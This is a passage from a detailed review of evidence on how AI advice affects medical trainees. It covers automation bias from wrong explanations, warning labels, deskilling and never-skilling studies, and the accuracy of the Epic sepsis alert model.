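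The size of the benefit is uncertain. *AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, is apparently an earlier version of the paper, with the same number of students and decisions. It reports that explanations led to a gain of 4.3 points when the AI was right and a loss of 4.6 when it was wrong. It gives the net effect as +3.2 points, but its figures work out at about +1.9, and the gains and losses would cancel out if the AI were right about 52% of the time. In both versions, explanations amplified the effect of right and wrong advice.

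### Formats that helped

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found a clearer benefit from step-by-step explanations. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group had no LLM support. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without support and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little or no explanation.

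Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify GPT-4's errors. Their figures on wrong advice only partly support this, because radiologists followed wrong advice much less often with step-by-step reasoning than with a ranked list, but about as often as with a minimal format that gave almost no explanation. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the minimal format. With the ranked list, they followed a wrong first choice in 80.0% of cases.

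Some of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from GPT-4's greater accuracy in that format. It was right in 80% of cases when asked to reason step by step and 75% when asked only for a diagnosis. Among cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage, although a separate analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right still favoured step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years' experience, and the step-by-step format contained only four wrong diagnoses, so the experiment provides little evidence about how trainees would handle wrong diagnoses presented with step-by-step reasoning.

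The result for ranked lists matters because the trainees Dreher and colleagues interviewed mostly used LLMs to suggest further diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete and discourage the reader from thinking of a sixth.

A skin-disease experiment compared other formats among nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that the doctors did best when they saw only the AI's prediction. Explanations written by an LLM improved their accuracy the least, although wrong ones did not mislead them. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which does not give the size of the difference. Orson Xu, who led the study, says experts can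 check an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence.

An explanation from image software may be a coloured region on a scan instead of text, and clinicians can misread that too. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports an experiment in which explanations helped expose a biased model less than regulators had hoped. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

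### Twenty hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 qualified physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI course. The course covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The physicians then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians and gave the other half error-free advice.

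Assessors who did not know which advice a physician had received scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% of cases with flawed advice.

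These averages cover six cases, three of which had planted errors. If those errors did not affect the other three cases, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points implies a loss of about 23 points on each flawed case. On the same assumption, the physicians still put the correct diagnosis first in more than half of the flawed cases, so many of them must have rejected the wrong recommendation or never opened it.

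The trial measures how much wrong advice harms the performance of trained physicians. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have done much worse, or no worse at all. As in the mammography experiment, the comparison group received correct advice instead of none, so part of the gap between the groups reflects the loss of useful help. Trainees might be more vulnerable to wrong advice than these physicians, as junior residents were in the breast-imaging experiment by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues.

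The study by Hayden and colleagues can't show that training helps either, because it had no group without the lecture on AI. Ong and colleagues describe a longer study, in which Xin and colleagues surveyed 372 senior medical students over 12 months of supervised use of AI tools. Students who used the tools more reported greater AI literacy later, and those with greater AI literacy reported better critical thinking. The students rated themselves, so the results may reflect confidence more than skill at catching errors.

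A general course can teach trainees that LLMs make mistakes, but they need medical knowledge to find the mistake in a particular answer. The two students in the rheumatology trial who questioned ChatGPT's diagnosis relied on such knowledge. A fair test of AI training would randomise trainees to a course or no course, then give both groups the same mixture of right and wrong advice.

### Warning labels

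ChatGPT displays a standing notice that it can make mistakes. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student chose between two diagnoses in three written cases, then read a message attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other diagnosis. Half the students also saw a prominent warning. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it.

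These students rarely deferred to ChatGPT, so the warning could do little to reduce deference. The odds of changing an answer with the warning were 0.46 to 2.59 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval), so the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. Kıyak's team had also made the cases ambiguous, with features of both diagnoses, so a student who switched was not necessarily following wrong advice. Among students who kept their answer, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

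Differences in knowledge probably partly explain the contrast with Teng and colleagues' students, who followed misleading explanations in most of their answers. Kıyak's students were further into their course and had also committed to a diagnosis before they saw the advice.

### Signals that change from case to case

A label that appears beside every answer doesn't show which answers are wrong. A more useful warning would vary with the case, like a percentage or a green, amber or red light. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, half of the students saw GPT-4o's top two choices with a probability for each, such as 70% and 30%, instead of a single recommendation.

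Without explanations, students who saw the percentages were right in 18.2% of cases where GPT-4o's first choice was wrong, compared with 10.4% for students who saw a single recommendation. When GPT-4o was right, the percentages lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 85.7%. Because GPT-4o was right far more often than it was wrong, the two effects nearly cancelled out, and overall accuracy was 67.7% with percentages and 68.1% without. The percentages may have helped because a second choice on the screen reminded students of the right answer, rather than because students became more cautious.

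When GPT-4o was wrong, explanations reduced the benefit of showing students percentages but did not eliminate it. Explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points among students who saw percentages and by 3.1 points among those who saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues argue that percentages backfire when combined with explanations, but students who saw both were still right more often in these cases than those who saw a single recommendation with an explanation (11.6% compared with 7.3%).

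A warning signal can be wrong. Suppose an AI gives wrong advice in 20 of 100 cases, and a warning light turns red in 12 of those 20 and in 8 of the 80 cases where the advice is right. Advice with a green light is now wrong in 8 of 80 cases, or 10%, compared with 20% overall. But if a trainee used to catch 30% of all errors and now checks only the red cases, they will miss all eight errors under a green light. The trainee could catch more errors in total while those eight patients are worse off than before. The trainee may also reject the eight correct recommendations under a red light.

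Such a signal works only if it separates right from wrong advice, and an AI's own confidence may not do that. Khanna and colleagues considered showing explanations only when GPT-4o's confidence was above a set level. GPT-4o was right in 74.4% of the cases above that level, which made up 52% of the total, compared with 73.4% of all cases. A signal based on that level would therefore have done almost nothing to separate right from wrong advice.

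They nevertheless estimate that this policy would improve accuracy by 4.4 points, compared with 3.3 points for explaining every case. The 4.4 points appear to apply only to the cases in which students would get an explanation. Averaged over all cases, the gain is about 2.3 points, less than the gain from explaining every case. Their proposal to show explanations only to weaker students seems to have the same problem, because the estimated gain of 4.7 points covers only half of the students.

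### Asking doctors to judge the AI

Another approach is to ask clinicians to judge the advice before they use it. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tested this with 20 physicians in Japan, who were on average six to seven years out of medical school. Each physician read 20 case histories taken by a widely used questionnaire app, along with the app's list of ten possible diagnoses. Half of the physicians were also asked to say, for every case, whether they thought the list contained the correct diagnosis. This group diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the other group. With only ten physicians in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

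The exercise did little because physicians often failed to notice when the AI's list was wrong. When the list contained the correct diagnosis, they said so in 87 of 100 readings, but when it did not, they noticed in only 36 of 100. At the end, they put the AI's accuracy at 72.5%, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the lists were right. Physicians who did not have to judge the lists put it at 45%. This gap may also be due to chance, but it does not suggest that judging the lists made anyone more sceptical.

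Physicians who judged a list correctly were much more likely to diagnose the patient correctly (54.5% compared with 20.8%). The same medical knowledge could explain both results, because a physician who recognises a collapsed lung can find it on the list and write it down. The difference therefore does not show that better judgement of AI produced better diagnoses.

### Planted errors and real ones

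Experiments must include enough wrong advice to measure its effects, and some of these included far more than a clinician would tolerate from a system in clinical use.

| Study | Share of advice that was wrong | Origin of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | All of it in the misleading group | Planted |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* | Half in one group, none in the other | Planted |
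| Sakamoto and colleagues | Half | The app's own, but the researchers chose the cases |
| Khanna and colleagues | 27% | GPT-4o's own |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 20% to 35%, depending on format | GPT-4's own |

Real error rates are not always lower. Sakamoto and colleagues drew their cases from 381 patients who had used the app at one hospital's outpatient department and were admitted within 30 days. The app's list lacked the final diagnosis for 55% of them. These patients were ill enough to need admission, and the app made its list before anyone had examined them, so the figure does not apply to outpatients in general or to other kinds of software.

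Whether a safeguard helps on balance also depends on how often the AI is wrong. In Teng and colleagues' trial, correct explanations added 2 points and misleading ones took away 12, so an AI would have to be right more than about 86% of the time for its explanations to help overall. The equivalent threshold from Khanna and colleagues was 44%. The two thresholds are not strictly comparable, because Teng's team compared explanations with no advice, and the 2-point gain may have been due to chance. Still, an AI that is right 73% of the time could harm students who have not yet started clinical work and help those a few years ahead of them.

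Written cases leave out ways a trainee on a ward can discover an error, such as going back to the patient, waiting for a test result or ringing a senior colleague. These experiments also did not reproduce the interruptions, other patients and tiredness that trainees face on a ward.

Planted errors may even make the task too easy, because trainees have a better chance of catching an error that researchers plant in an easy case. Khanna and colleagues' averages imply that students' first answers were right about 61% of the time when GPT-4o was right, but only about 32% when it was wrong. GPT-4o tended to fail on questions that students also found hard, so when its advice was wrong, most students' own first answers were wrong too.

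## What trainees can do when the AI is switched off

The experiments described so far measured trainees' decisions when they could see the AI's advice, but not their unaided performance, which is how well they do the task with the AI switched off. Unaided performance matters because software sometimes fails and trainees move to hospitals that don't have it. It also matters when the software is running, since a trainee who reads X-rays poorly alone has little basis for checking its output.

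A better score with AI is weak evidence of what a trainee is learning. A resident who finds 43 of 100 abnormalities alone and 53 with AI might, a year later, find 55, 43 or 35 alone.

### Three kinds of skill loss and what would prove them

*Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (Berzin, 2025) describes three ways AI might leave clinicians less capable: deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling. Each is a different event and would need different evidence, though people often use the terms loosely.

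Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a clinician once had. To prove it, researchers need to measure how well clinicians perform unaided before starting to use AI and again after a period of use. They also need a comparison group that works without AI over the same period, because performance can fall for other reasons.

Never-skilling means that a trainee fails to develop a skill. Comparing scores before and after training is of little use for detecting it, because a novice's scores rise in almost any year of training, even one in which AI slowed learning. Proving never-skilling would require comparing trainees who used AI with similar trainees who learned without it, and testing them late enough for most of the latter to have acquired the skill. Trainees who learn more slowly with AI but catch up later were only delayed, which is less serious. *AI-induced deskilling in medicine*, a literature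 review, uses the term "upskilling inhibition" for having fewer opportunities to acquire a skill. That could cause never-skilling, but a trainee who reads half as many X-rays alone might still reach the required standard.

Mis-skilling occurs when a clinician learns an AI's error as if it were correct. Overall accuracy can't reveal it, so researchers have to look at which mistakes people make. The fracture software in the Leipzig study, for example, often raised false alarms at children's growth plates. To prove mis-skilling, researchers would have to show that, with the software off, residents who had trained with it diagnosed fractures at healthy growth plates more often than residents who had trained without it.

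*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* treats cases where clinicians abandon a correct judgement after wrong AI advice as evidence of mis-skilling. That seems too generous, because each case shows a single commission error, and the clinician may judge the next similar case correctly. The article more usefully notes that expertise is uneven. A senior clinician may have a weak illness script for a particular presentation, and could presumably fail to develop a better one if AI always supplied the answer.

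### How never-skilling might happen

In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* Perspective on never-skilling, Nan Liu of Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore and his team propose three processes. Cottingham (2026) describes them in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*.

The first is a failure to acquire skills. If AI supplies the answers, students never have to learn to reason their way to them. If software had suggested pulmonary embolism as soon as the breathless woman arrived, the first-year doctor could have ordered the scan without asking himself what else causes breathlessness, or what in her recent history made a clot likely. He would have treated her correctly, but his illness script of pulmonary embolism might be no richer than before.

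Liu's team call the second process a calibration deficit, meaning that learners don't know when to trust the AI's output and when to verify it. Calibration here refers to trust in the AI, not confidence in one's own answers. A student who rarely works out an answer alone has few chances to discover where the AI goes wrong.

The third process, metacognitive erosion, is a weakening of self-monitoring. Students stop examining their own reasoning and no longer recognise when they are uncertain, so they see less reason to ask for help.

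The processes could reinforce one another, as when a trainee with weak knowledge misses the AI's errors, comes to trust it more, and so practises less. Researchers could test for each separately. Trainees who had not acquired the skill would score lower on unaided tests. Those with poorly calibrated trust would accept wrong advice nearly as often as right advice, and those with weakened self-monitoring would be about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Teng and colleagues saw this last pattern in students who read misleading explanations, but their experiment tested the immediate effect of advice, so it can't show whether self-monitoring erodes over months of use.

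The Perspective presents an argument rather than trial results. Monnerat, in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, calls it "a cautious but important concern". The commentary *AI In Dental Education* has already applied the idea to dentistry, where trainees also have to learn manual skills.

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* bases part of the case for never-skilling on the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps a learner with no mental framework for a task may become redundant or disruptive once the learner has built one. On its own, this effect supports giving novices plenty of guidance and withdrawing it as they improve. It supports keeping AI away from beginners only if the AI's help prevents them from building the framework, which is the point in dispute.

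### Eight residents and 500 chest X-rays

In the most direct test in trainees, published in 2023, eight radiology residents read 500 chest X-rays for five abnormalities: air around the lung, fluid around the lung, filled air spaces inside the lung, nodules, and masses in the middle of the chest.

All eight residents read the first 150 images alone. Their median sensitivity was 43% (range 35% to 57%). The researchers then divided them into two groups of equal performance and experience. For the next 200 images, one group used detection software as a second reader while the other read the same images without it. Both groups read the last 150 images unaided.

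| Stage and measure | Group that had used the software | Group that never used it |
|---|---|---|
| Middle 200 images, software on for one group: sensitivity | 53% | 43% |
| Specificity | 94% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 86% | 81% |
| Last 150 images, software off for both: sensitivity | 44% | 46% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

The software clearly helped while it was on, but the researchers detected no lasting gain or loss in the residents' own performance. Residents who had seen its marks on 200 images did no better afterwards than residents who had not. Their final sensitivity was 44%, close to the other group's 46% and to the 43% at which the residents had started.

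The second group's results make the experiment a weak test of never-skilling. After reading 350 images without the software, these residents were still at about 46%. Practice of this kind had taught them little, so there was little learning for AI to prevent. The exposure was also too short to test deskilling well, since 200 images is a small fraction of what a resident reads in training.

Eight readers can't establish that two groups are the same, either. In the final stage, the first group found 309 of 696 abnormalities and the second group 317. If every reading were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6 points worse to 4 points better for residents who had used the software. But these readings came from only four people in each group, and people differ. A rough formula gives the smallest true difference that a comparison of two groups would detect four times out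 of five:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × SD × √(2 ÷ n)

Here SD is the standard deviation between people and n is the size of each group. An SD of about 8 points would fit the range of the residents' starting scores, and with four people in each group, the formula then gives about 16 points. Matching the groups on their starting scores helps somewhat, but the experiment could easily have missed a loss of 5 or even 10 points.

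Some studies use terms such as "upskilling" without testing trainees after the AI is switched off. In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) studied eight radiology residents in Brescia, Italy. The residents scored how badly COVID-19 had affected the lungs on 150 X-rays: 50 without AI, 50 with AI on request, and 50 with the AI's scores always visible. With the AI, they made smaller errors and agreed with one another more. Savardi and colleagues call this upskilling, and they use "deskilling" for residents' failure to resist the AI's errors. Both terms describe performance with the AI available. The study did not test the residents without AI afterwards, so it cannot show whether their own skills had improved or declined.

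### Experienced endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. The researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies that these doctors performed without AI, some before their centres introduced detection software and some after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% before the software arrived to 22.4% afterwards. This rate is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that may become cancer.

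A six-point fall in the adenoma detection rate means 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma in every 1,000 examined. Earlier observational research linked each extra percentage point in the detection rate to a roughly 3% lower risk of cancer appearing between examinations, so a lasting fall of this size would matter to patients.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. If the procedures were split evenly between the two periods, the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from about 1.5 to 10.5 points. The real uncertainty is greater, because just 19 doctors performed the procedures.

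The study's main weakness is its before-and-after design. It had no parallel group of endoscopists who continued without AI, so other changes over the same period could have contributed. Patients in the second period may have been younger or at lower risk, or the clinics may have become busier, leaving less time for each examination. Differences between patients can greatly affect detection rates. In five trials of less experienced endoscopists, the rate without AI ranged from 16.2% to 61.0%, depending partly on who the patients were and why they needed the examination. Exposure to AI still predicted lower unaided detection after the Polish researchers adjusted for other factors, according to Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*. However, researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured.

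Even if the software did cause the fall, the endoscopists may still have the skill but watch the screen less closely without the boxes they are used to seeing around suspicious spots. A single comparison between two periods can't show whether they have lost ability for the long term or have a lapse in attention that might pass within a week of working without the software. Sánchez concludes that this kind of evidence does not establish how large or lasting the effects of relying on AI are.

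The Polish study doesn't show how AI affects novices, because its participants had learned to find adenomas long before they had the software. Novices have less skill to lose, so their unaided detection rate would probably rise during training whether or not AI slowed their learning. The software might harm novices more than experienced doctors if it replaced practice they needed, or less if it taught them what to look for.

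### Trainee endoscopists with the software on

*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients. Four of the trials involved endoscopists in formal training, and the fifth involved independent practitioners who had performed fewer than 2,000 colonoscopies. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 46.2% of patients with detection software and 38.2% without it. After weighting the trials, Altal and colleagues estimate a gain of 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 11.0), or one more patient with a detected adenoma for every 15 examinations. The benefit remained when they excluded the trial of independent practitioners.

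The extra adenomas may have been mostly small. The software made no detectable difference to the share of patients with an advanced adenoma, the kind most likely to become cancer, but there were too few cases to rule out an effect in either direction. In the only trial that reported it, endoscopists removed harmless tissue from 52.1% of patients with the software and 35.0% without it.

None of the five trials later tested the trainees without AI. Altal and colleagues therefore treat the software as an aid to performance and call its educational effect the most important unanswered question in this literature.

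The trials included colonoscopies without AI, but these don't show how learning with AI affects what trainees can do without it. Researchers in the US trial, for example, randomised procedure rooms and trainees' working days, so a trainee could have the software on Monday and not on Tuesday. The examinations without AI therefore did not come from a separate group that had learned without it. In two of the trials, an expert examined each patient again after the trainee. This showed how many adenomas the trainee had missed that day, but not what the trainee had learned.

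Altal and colleagues also suggest that harm could arise if trainees wait for the software to flag growths, because they may pay less attention to subtle changes in the bowel lining or look less carefully behind its folds. They offer this as a possibility to test, not as a reason to keep the software out of training. They propose judging AI the way educators judge virtual-reality simulators, by whether the skill carries over to real patients.

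### When trainees did learn

Zhou and colleagues tested whether AI guidance could teach surgical trainees to stitch a kidney with a robot. They trained a model on recordings of 40 operations by experienced surgeons. During practice, the model predicted the path an expert's instrument would take next and drew it on the trainee's screen as a red line, with a yellow arrow showing the overall direction.

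Twenty-four trainees, all with less than ten hours' experience of keyhole surgery, each closed ten standard wounds in pig kidneys over seven days. A computer assigned half of them to see the guidance. No trainee saw it on the first, fifth or tenth attempt, so those attempts measured unaided performance. The surgeons who reviewed the videos didn't know which group each trainee was in.

Both groups started with an average skill score of 11.8 out of 30. By the tenth attempt, trainees who had practised with guidance scored 20.9, compared with 17.7 for the others. The guided trainees finished in 310 seconds on average, against 383, and the largest gap they left in the wound averaged 3.5 mm, against 5.3 mm. They did better on six of the eight measures. They did not make significantly fewer failed stitching attempts, and by then neither group was tearing the tissue.

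The result is evidence against the idea that practising with AI help always makes trainees perform worse when it is switched off. The advantage lasted at least two days, from the last guided practice on day five to the final test on day seven. The researchers did not test the trainees after that or in an operating theatre. Trainees gave the system a relatively low rating for helping them depend on it less, and they still preferred to have the line on the screen.

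Differences between Zhou's experiment and the chest X-ray one may explain their opposite results. Zhou's comparison group improved substantially, so the AI could speed up learning that was already happening. The red line also continuously showed trainees how to perform the movement, which they had to make with their own hands. A mark on an X-ray shows where something may be, but not how a radiologist would notice it. But Zhou's comparison group had no equivalent coaching, so the trial can't show whether the AI taught better than a surgeon standing beside the trainee.

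*Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice Education* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 studies, seven of them randomised trials, with 1,647 students and trainees. Learners taught with AI scored 0.43 standard deviations higher on clinical reasoning and critical thinking than the comparison group (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.65). If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner taught with AI did better than about two-thirds of the comparison group. The gains in knowledge and practical ability were larger, at 0.72 and 1.25 standard deviations, but varied so much between studies that the averages are a poor guide to what any one course would achieve.

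Most of these courses used chatbots for teaching, and others used simulated patients. They lasted from 20 minutes to 16 weeks. In one Turkish study, students practised taking a medical history from a chatbot on top of their usual teaching, so the extra practice may have helped as much as the AI. The meta-analysis supports using AI to teach, but it has little bearing on a nurse who learns to recognise deteriorating patients on a ward where a risk score has already flagged them.

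*Flight rules for clinical AI* refers to growing evidence that learners gain shallower knowledge from AI tools than from self-directed study. Padmavathi, Murugan and colleagues (2026) found the reverse for factual recall in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Versus Traditional Learning and Long-Term Knowledge Retention*. Second-year medical students in India spent an hour studying one group of antibiotics from textbooks and, at least a month later, an hour studying another group with ChatGPT, Gemini or NotebookLM. They took supervised short-answer tests before each session, immediately afterwards, a week later and a month later.

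The students averaged 21.7 out of 30 immediately after studying with textbooks and 25.1 immediately after studying with AI. A month later, the averages were 7.8 and 15.5. The students kept 35.9% of their first score after using textbooks and 61.4% after using AI.

These differences are large, but the researchers did not randomise the order or the topics. Every student first used textbooks to study aminoglycosides, then AI to study quinolones. Quinolones may be easier to remember. By the second round, the students had also taken the follow-up tests once, so they may have expected them and revised. A month after using textbooks, their average score was barely higher than the 6.3 they had scored before studying. They lost so much of what they had learned that they may not have taken the first round very seriously.

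### Whether supervision and effort explain the differences

Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking*, followed 372 medical students who used AI on hospital rotations rather than in a lesson. This is the supervised 12-month study that Ong and colleagues attribute to Xin and colleagues. The students used image-reading software and decision support built into patient records, and completed questionnaires at the start, after six months and after a year.

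The researchers used a cross-lagged panel model, which tests whether students who use AI more at one point later score higher than their own earlier scores would predict, and whether the reverse is also true. Greater use predicted higher AI literacy and better critical thinking, and AI literacy partly explained the link between use and critical thinking. The link through AI literacy was stronger among students who had more experience with technology and wanted to master the subject, and weaker among those mainly concerned with performing well.

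Nobody assigned students to use the AI more or less, so keen students may have both used it more and developed faster. Students also rated their own critical thinking, and someone whose self-monitoring had weakened in the way Liu's team fear might still give themselves a high rating. A diagnostic test without the AI would have been more informative.

In their editorial, Ong and colleagues try to reconcile these encouraging results with those of Teng and colleagues, whose students gained nothing from correct explanations. The most obvious difference they identify is supervision, since the students on rotations had experienced clinicians beside them, while Teng's students answered examination questions without such guidance. They also note that students on rotations could work through real cases with the AI, whereas Teng's students read finished explanations. Laurah Turner, who leads work on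 AI in education at the University of Cincinnati's medical school, makes a similar distinction in her interview with Cottingham. In her experience, AI weakens skills when it replaces mental effort but may build them when it demands effort.

This account is plausible, and the suturing trial fits it. But every student in the 12-month study had supervision, so the study can't show what supervision contributed. The two groups of students also differed in seniority, the kind of AI they used and how long they used it. The simplest explanation may be that one team scored answers while the other collected self-ratings, in which case the findings may not conflict.

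The chest X-ray experiment is a problem for the simplest version of the argument about effort. Software used as a second reader normally shows its marks only after the resident has examined the image. If that happened here, the residents did the mental work before seeing where the software disagreed, yet retained no benefit. They may also have needed someone to explain why a mark was right or wrong, or 200 images may have been too few.

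Cottingham reports that Turner warned against comparing the fall in adenoma detection with a report that residents made fewer errors when reading X-rays with AI. The studies differed in participants, design and specialty. Turner says nobody has done the research needed for a clean, matched comparison.

### A trial that could settle the question

Such a trial would randomise trainees rather than patients, near the start of their training. One group would learn with the AI and another without it. A third group could see the AI's answer only after committing to their own, to test the argument about effort.

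All three groups would take the same unaided tests at the start, at regular intervals, and again some months after the AI was withdrawn. Some of these measurements could come from AI-free exams that trainees already take. For colonoscopy, Altal and colleagues suggest counting the adenomas trainees find without AI, including those in the right side of the bowel, which is harder to examine, and recording how carefully trainees inspect the bowel lining.

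The trial would have to last long enough for the comparison group to become competent. Altal and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' miss rate for adenomas fell below 25% only after about 450 colonoscopies. A trial that stopped after 50 colonoscopies might mistake a slow start for never-skilling, or miss harm that appeared later. They also cite evidence that a trainee's detection rate predicts performance after training and improves little once training ends, so a gap at that point could persist for years.

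Repeated tests would help distinguish the possible outcomes. If the AI group fell behind and stayed below the required standard, that would be never-skilling, whereas a gap that closed with further training would be a delay. If scores dropped when the AI was withdrawn but recovered within days, that would suggest trainees had stopped paying close attention, not that they lacked the skill. To detect mis-skilling, the tests would need to include cases the software is known to get wrong, to show whether trainees who had used it repeated its errors. Asking trainees how confident they were in each answer would show whether their self-monitoring had weakened. A further session with the AI on and giving some wrong advice would show whether they knew when to trust it.

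Researchers can estimate how many trainees they would need with the formula used for the chest X-ray experiment. If the standard deviation among trainees were again 8 points, reliably detecting a 5-point difference would take about 40 trainees per group, or 120 in a trial with three groups. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 112 per group. One hospital could rarely supply so many, so several would have to take part.

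Keeping the groups separate would be difficult. Trainees in the group without AI could open a chatbot on their own phones, and many already do. Researchers could ask them to log their chatbot use, or focus on image detectors, which are easier to control. It may also be hard to justify withholding software that finds more adenomas. Researchers could show the software's marks only to the supervising doctor, who could step in before the trainee missed a growth. Patients would then keep most of the benefit while the trainee learned to look without help. The software would probably change during a trial of several years, so researchers would have to decide whether to freeze one version or let trainees use whatever their hospitals had installed.

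## False alerts and the habit of dismissing them

Over several shifts, a junior doctor or nurse may see many alerts, most of them false, and learn from them how much attention to give the next one. Sepsis alerts are the clearest example, because hundreds of US hospitals use the same commercial model and several independent teams have measured how often it is wrong.

### From a pulse reading to a pop-up

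Suppose the hospital treating the breathless woman screens its patients for sepsis. A nurse enters her pulse, breathing rate and temperature, and the laboratory adds her blood results. A late or missing entry can delay everything that follows. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the medical records company Epic Systems, can't produce reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of the model at four US health systems. For this reason, it excluded between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system.

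Next, the software applies a rule or calculates a score. A rule might count abnormal signs, such as a fast pulse and a high temperature. Epic's model combines many pieces of data into a score from 0 to 100, which it updates every 15 minutes. The score ranks patients by risk, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. Each hospital chooses the threshold that triggers an alert.

In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied two Houston emergency departments where a pop-up alerted both doctors and nurses to possible sepsis. *Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems* describes a Mayo Clinic intensive care unit where a pager alerted a nursing team leader, who decided whether to call the rapid response team.

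Some trainees hear about the same alert twice. In *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, Hijjawi and Ssentongo (2026) surveyed residents and fellows (doctors in advanced specialty training) at a Penn State teaching hospital. A third of those who knew the hospital's sepsis alert said nurses had also told them about it.

At Penn State, the pop-up appeared whenever a doctor opened the chart of an adult who met the criteria. The doctor could go to the chart, open a page of treatment advice, or record why the patient did not need treatment. Recording a reason silenced the alert for a while, but doctors couldn't tell this from the screen, and 45% of the trainees who knew the alert didn't know how to suppress it. A trainee who clicked past it would presumably see it again the next time they opened the chart.

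A sepsis alert for the breathless woman would be false, because she has a clot, not an infection. The first-year doctor would be right to reject sepsis, but he would still need to explain the fast pulse and breathing that set off the alert.

### Alerts for 1,000 inpatients

In 2021, an earlier team led by Wong published an independent validation of the model's first version, based on about 38,500 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. About 7% of the patients had sepsis. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83% at the hospital's chosen threshold. Applied to 1,000 inpatients, these figures give the following:

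| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

About one alert in eight is correct (23 of 181, or 13%). The study reported 12% because the exact share of stays with sepsis was 6.6%, rather than the rounded 7% used here. An alert therefore raises a patient's chance of having sepsis from 7% to about 13%, while no alert lowers it only to about 6%.

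Clinicians would also already know about the sepsis in many of the 23 correct alerts. The Michigan team found that the model flagged only 183 septic patients whom clinicians had not treated with antibiotics in time, which corresponds to about 5 of the 23.

The model's design may partly explain this. Version 1 used antibiotics as one of its predictors, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them could raise the score. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Kamran and colleagues that counted only scores from before treatment began. This lowered the area under the curve from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

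### Moving the threshold

A hospital can lower the threshold to miss fewer septic patients, but this produces more false alerts. Dutta and colleagues measured this trade-off for version 2 at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham. The model ran silently, so its scores could not affect care. Of 198,494 hospital visits, 2.9% involved sepsis by the definition used to train the model. The table scales two of their results to 1,000 visits, 29 of them with sepsis.

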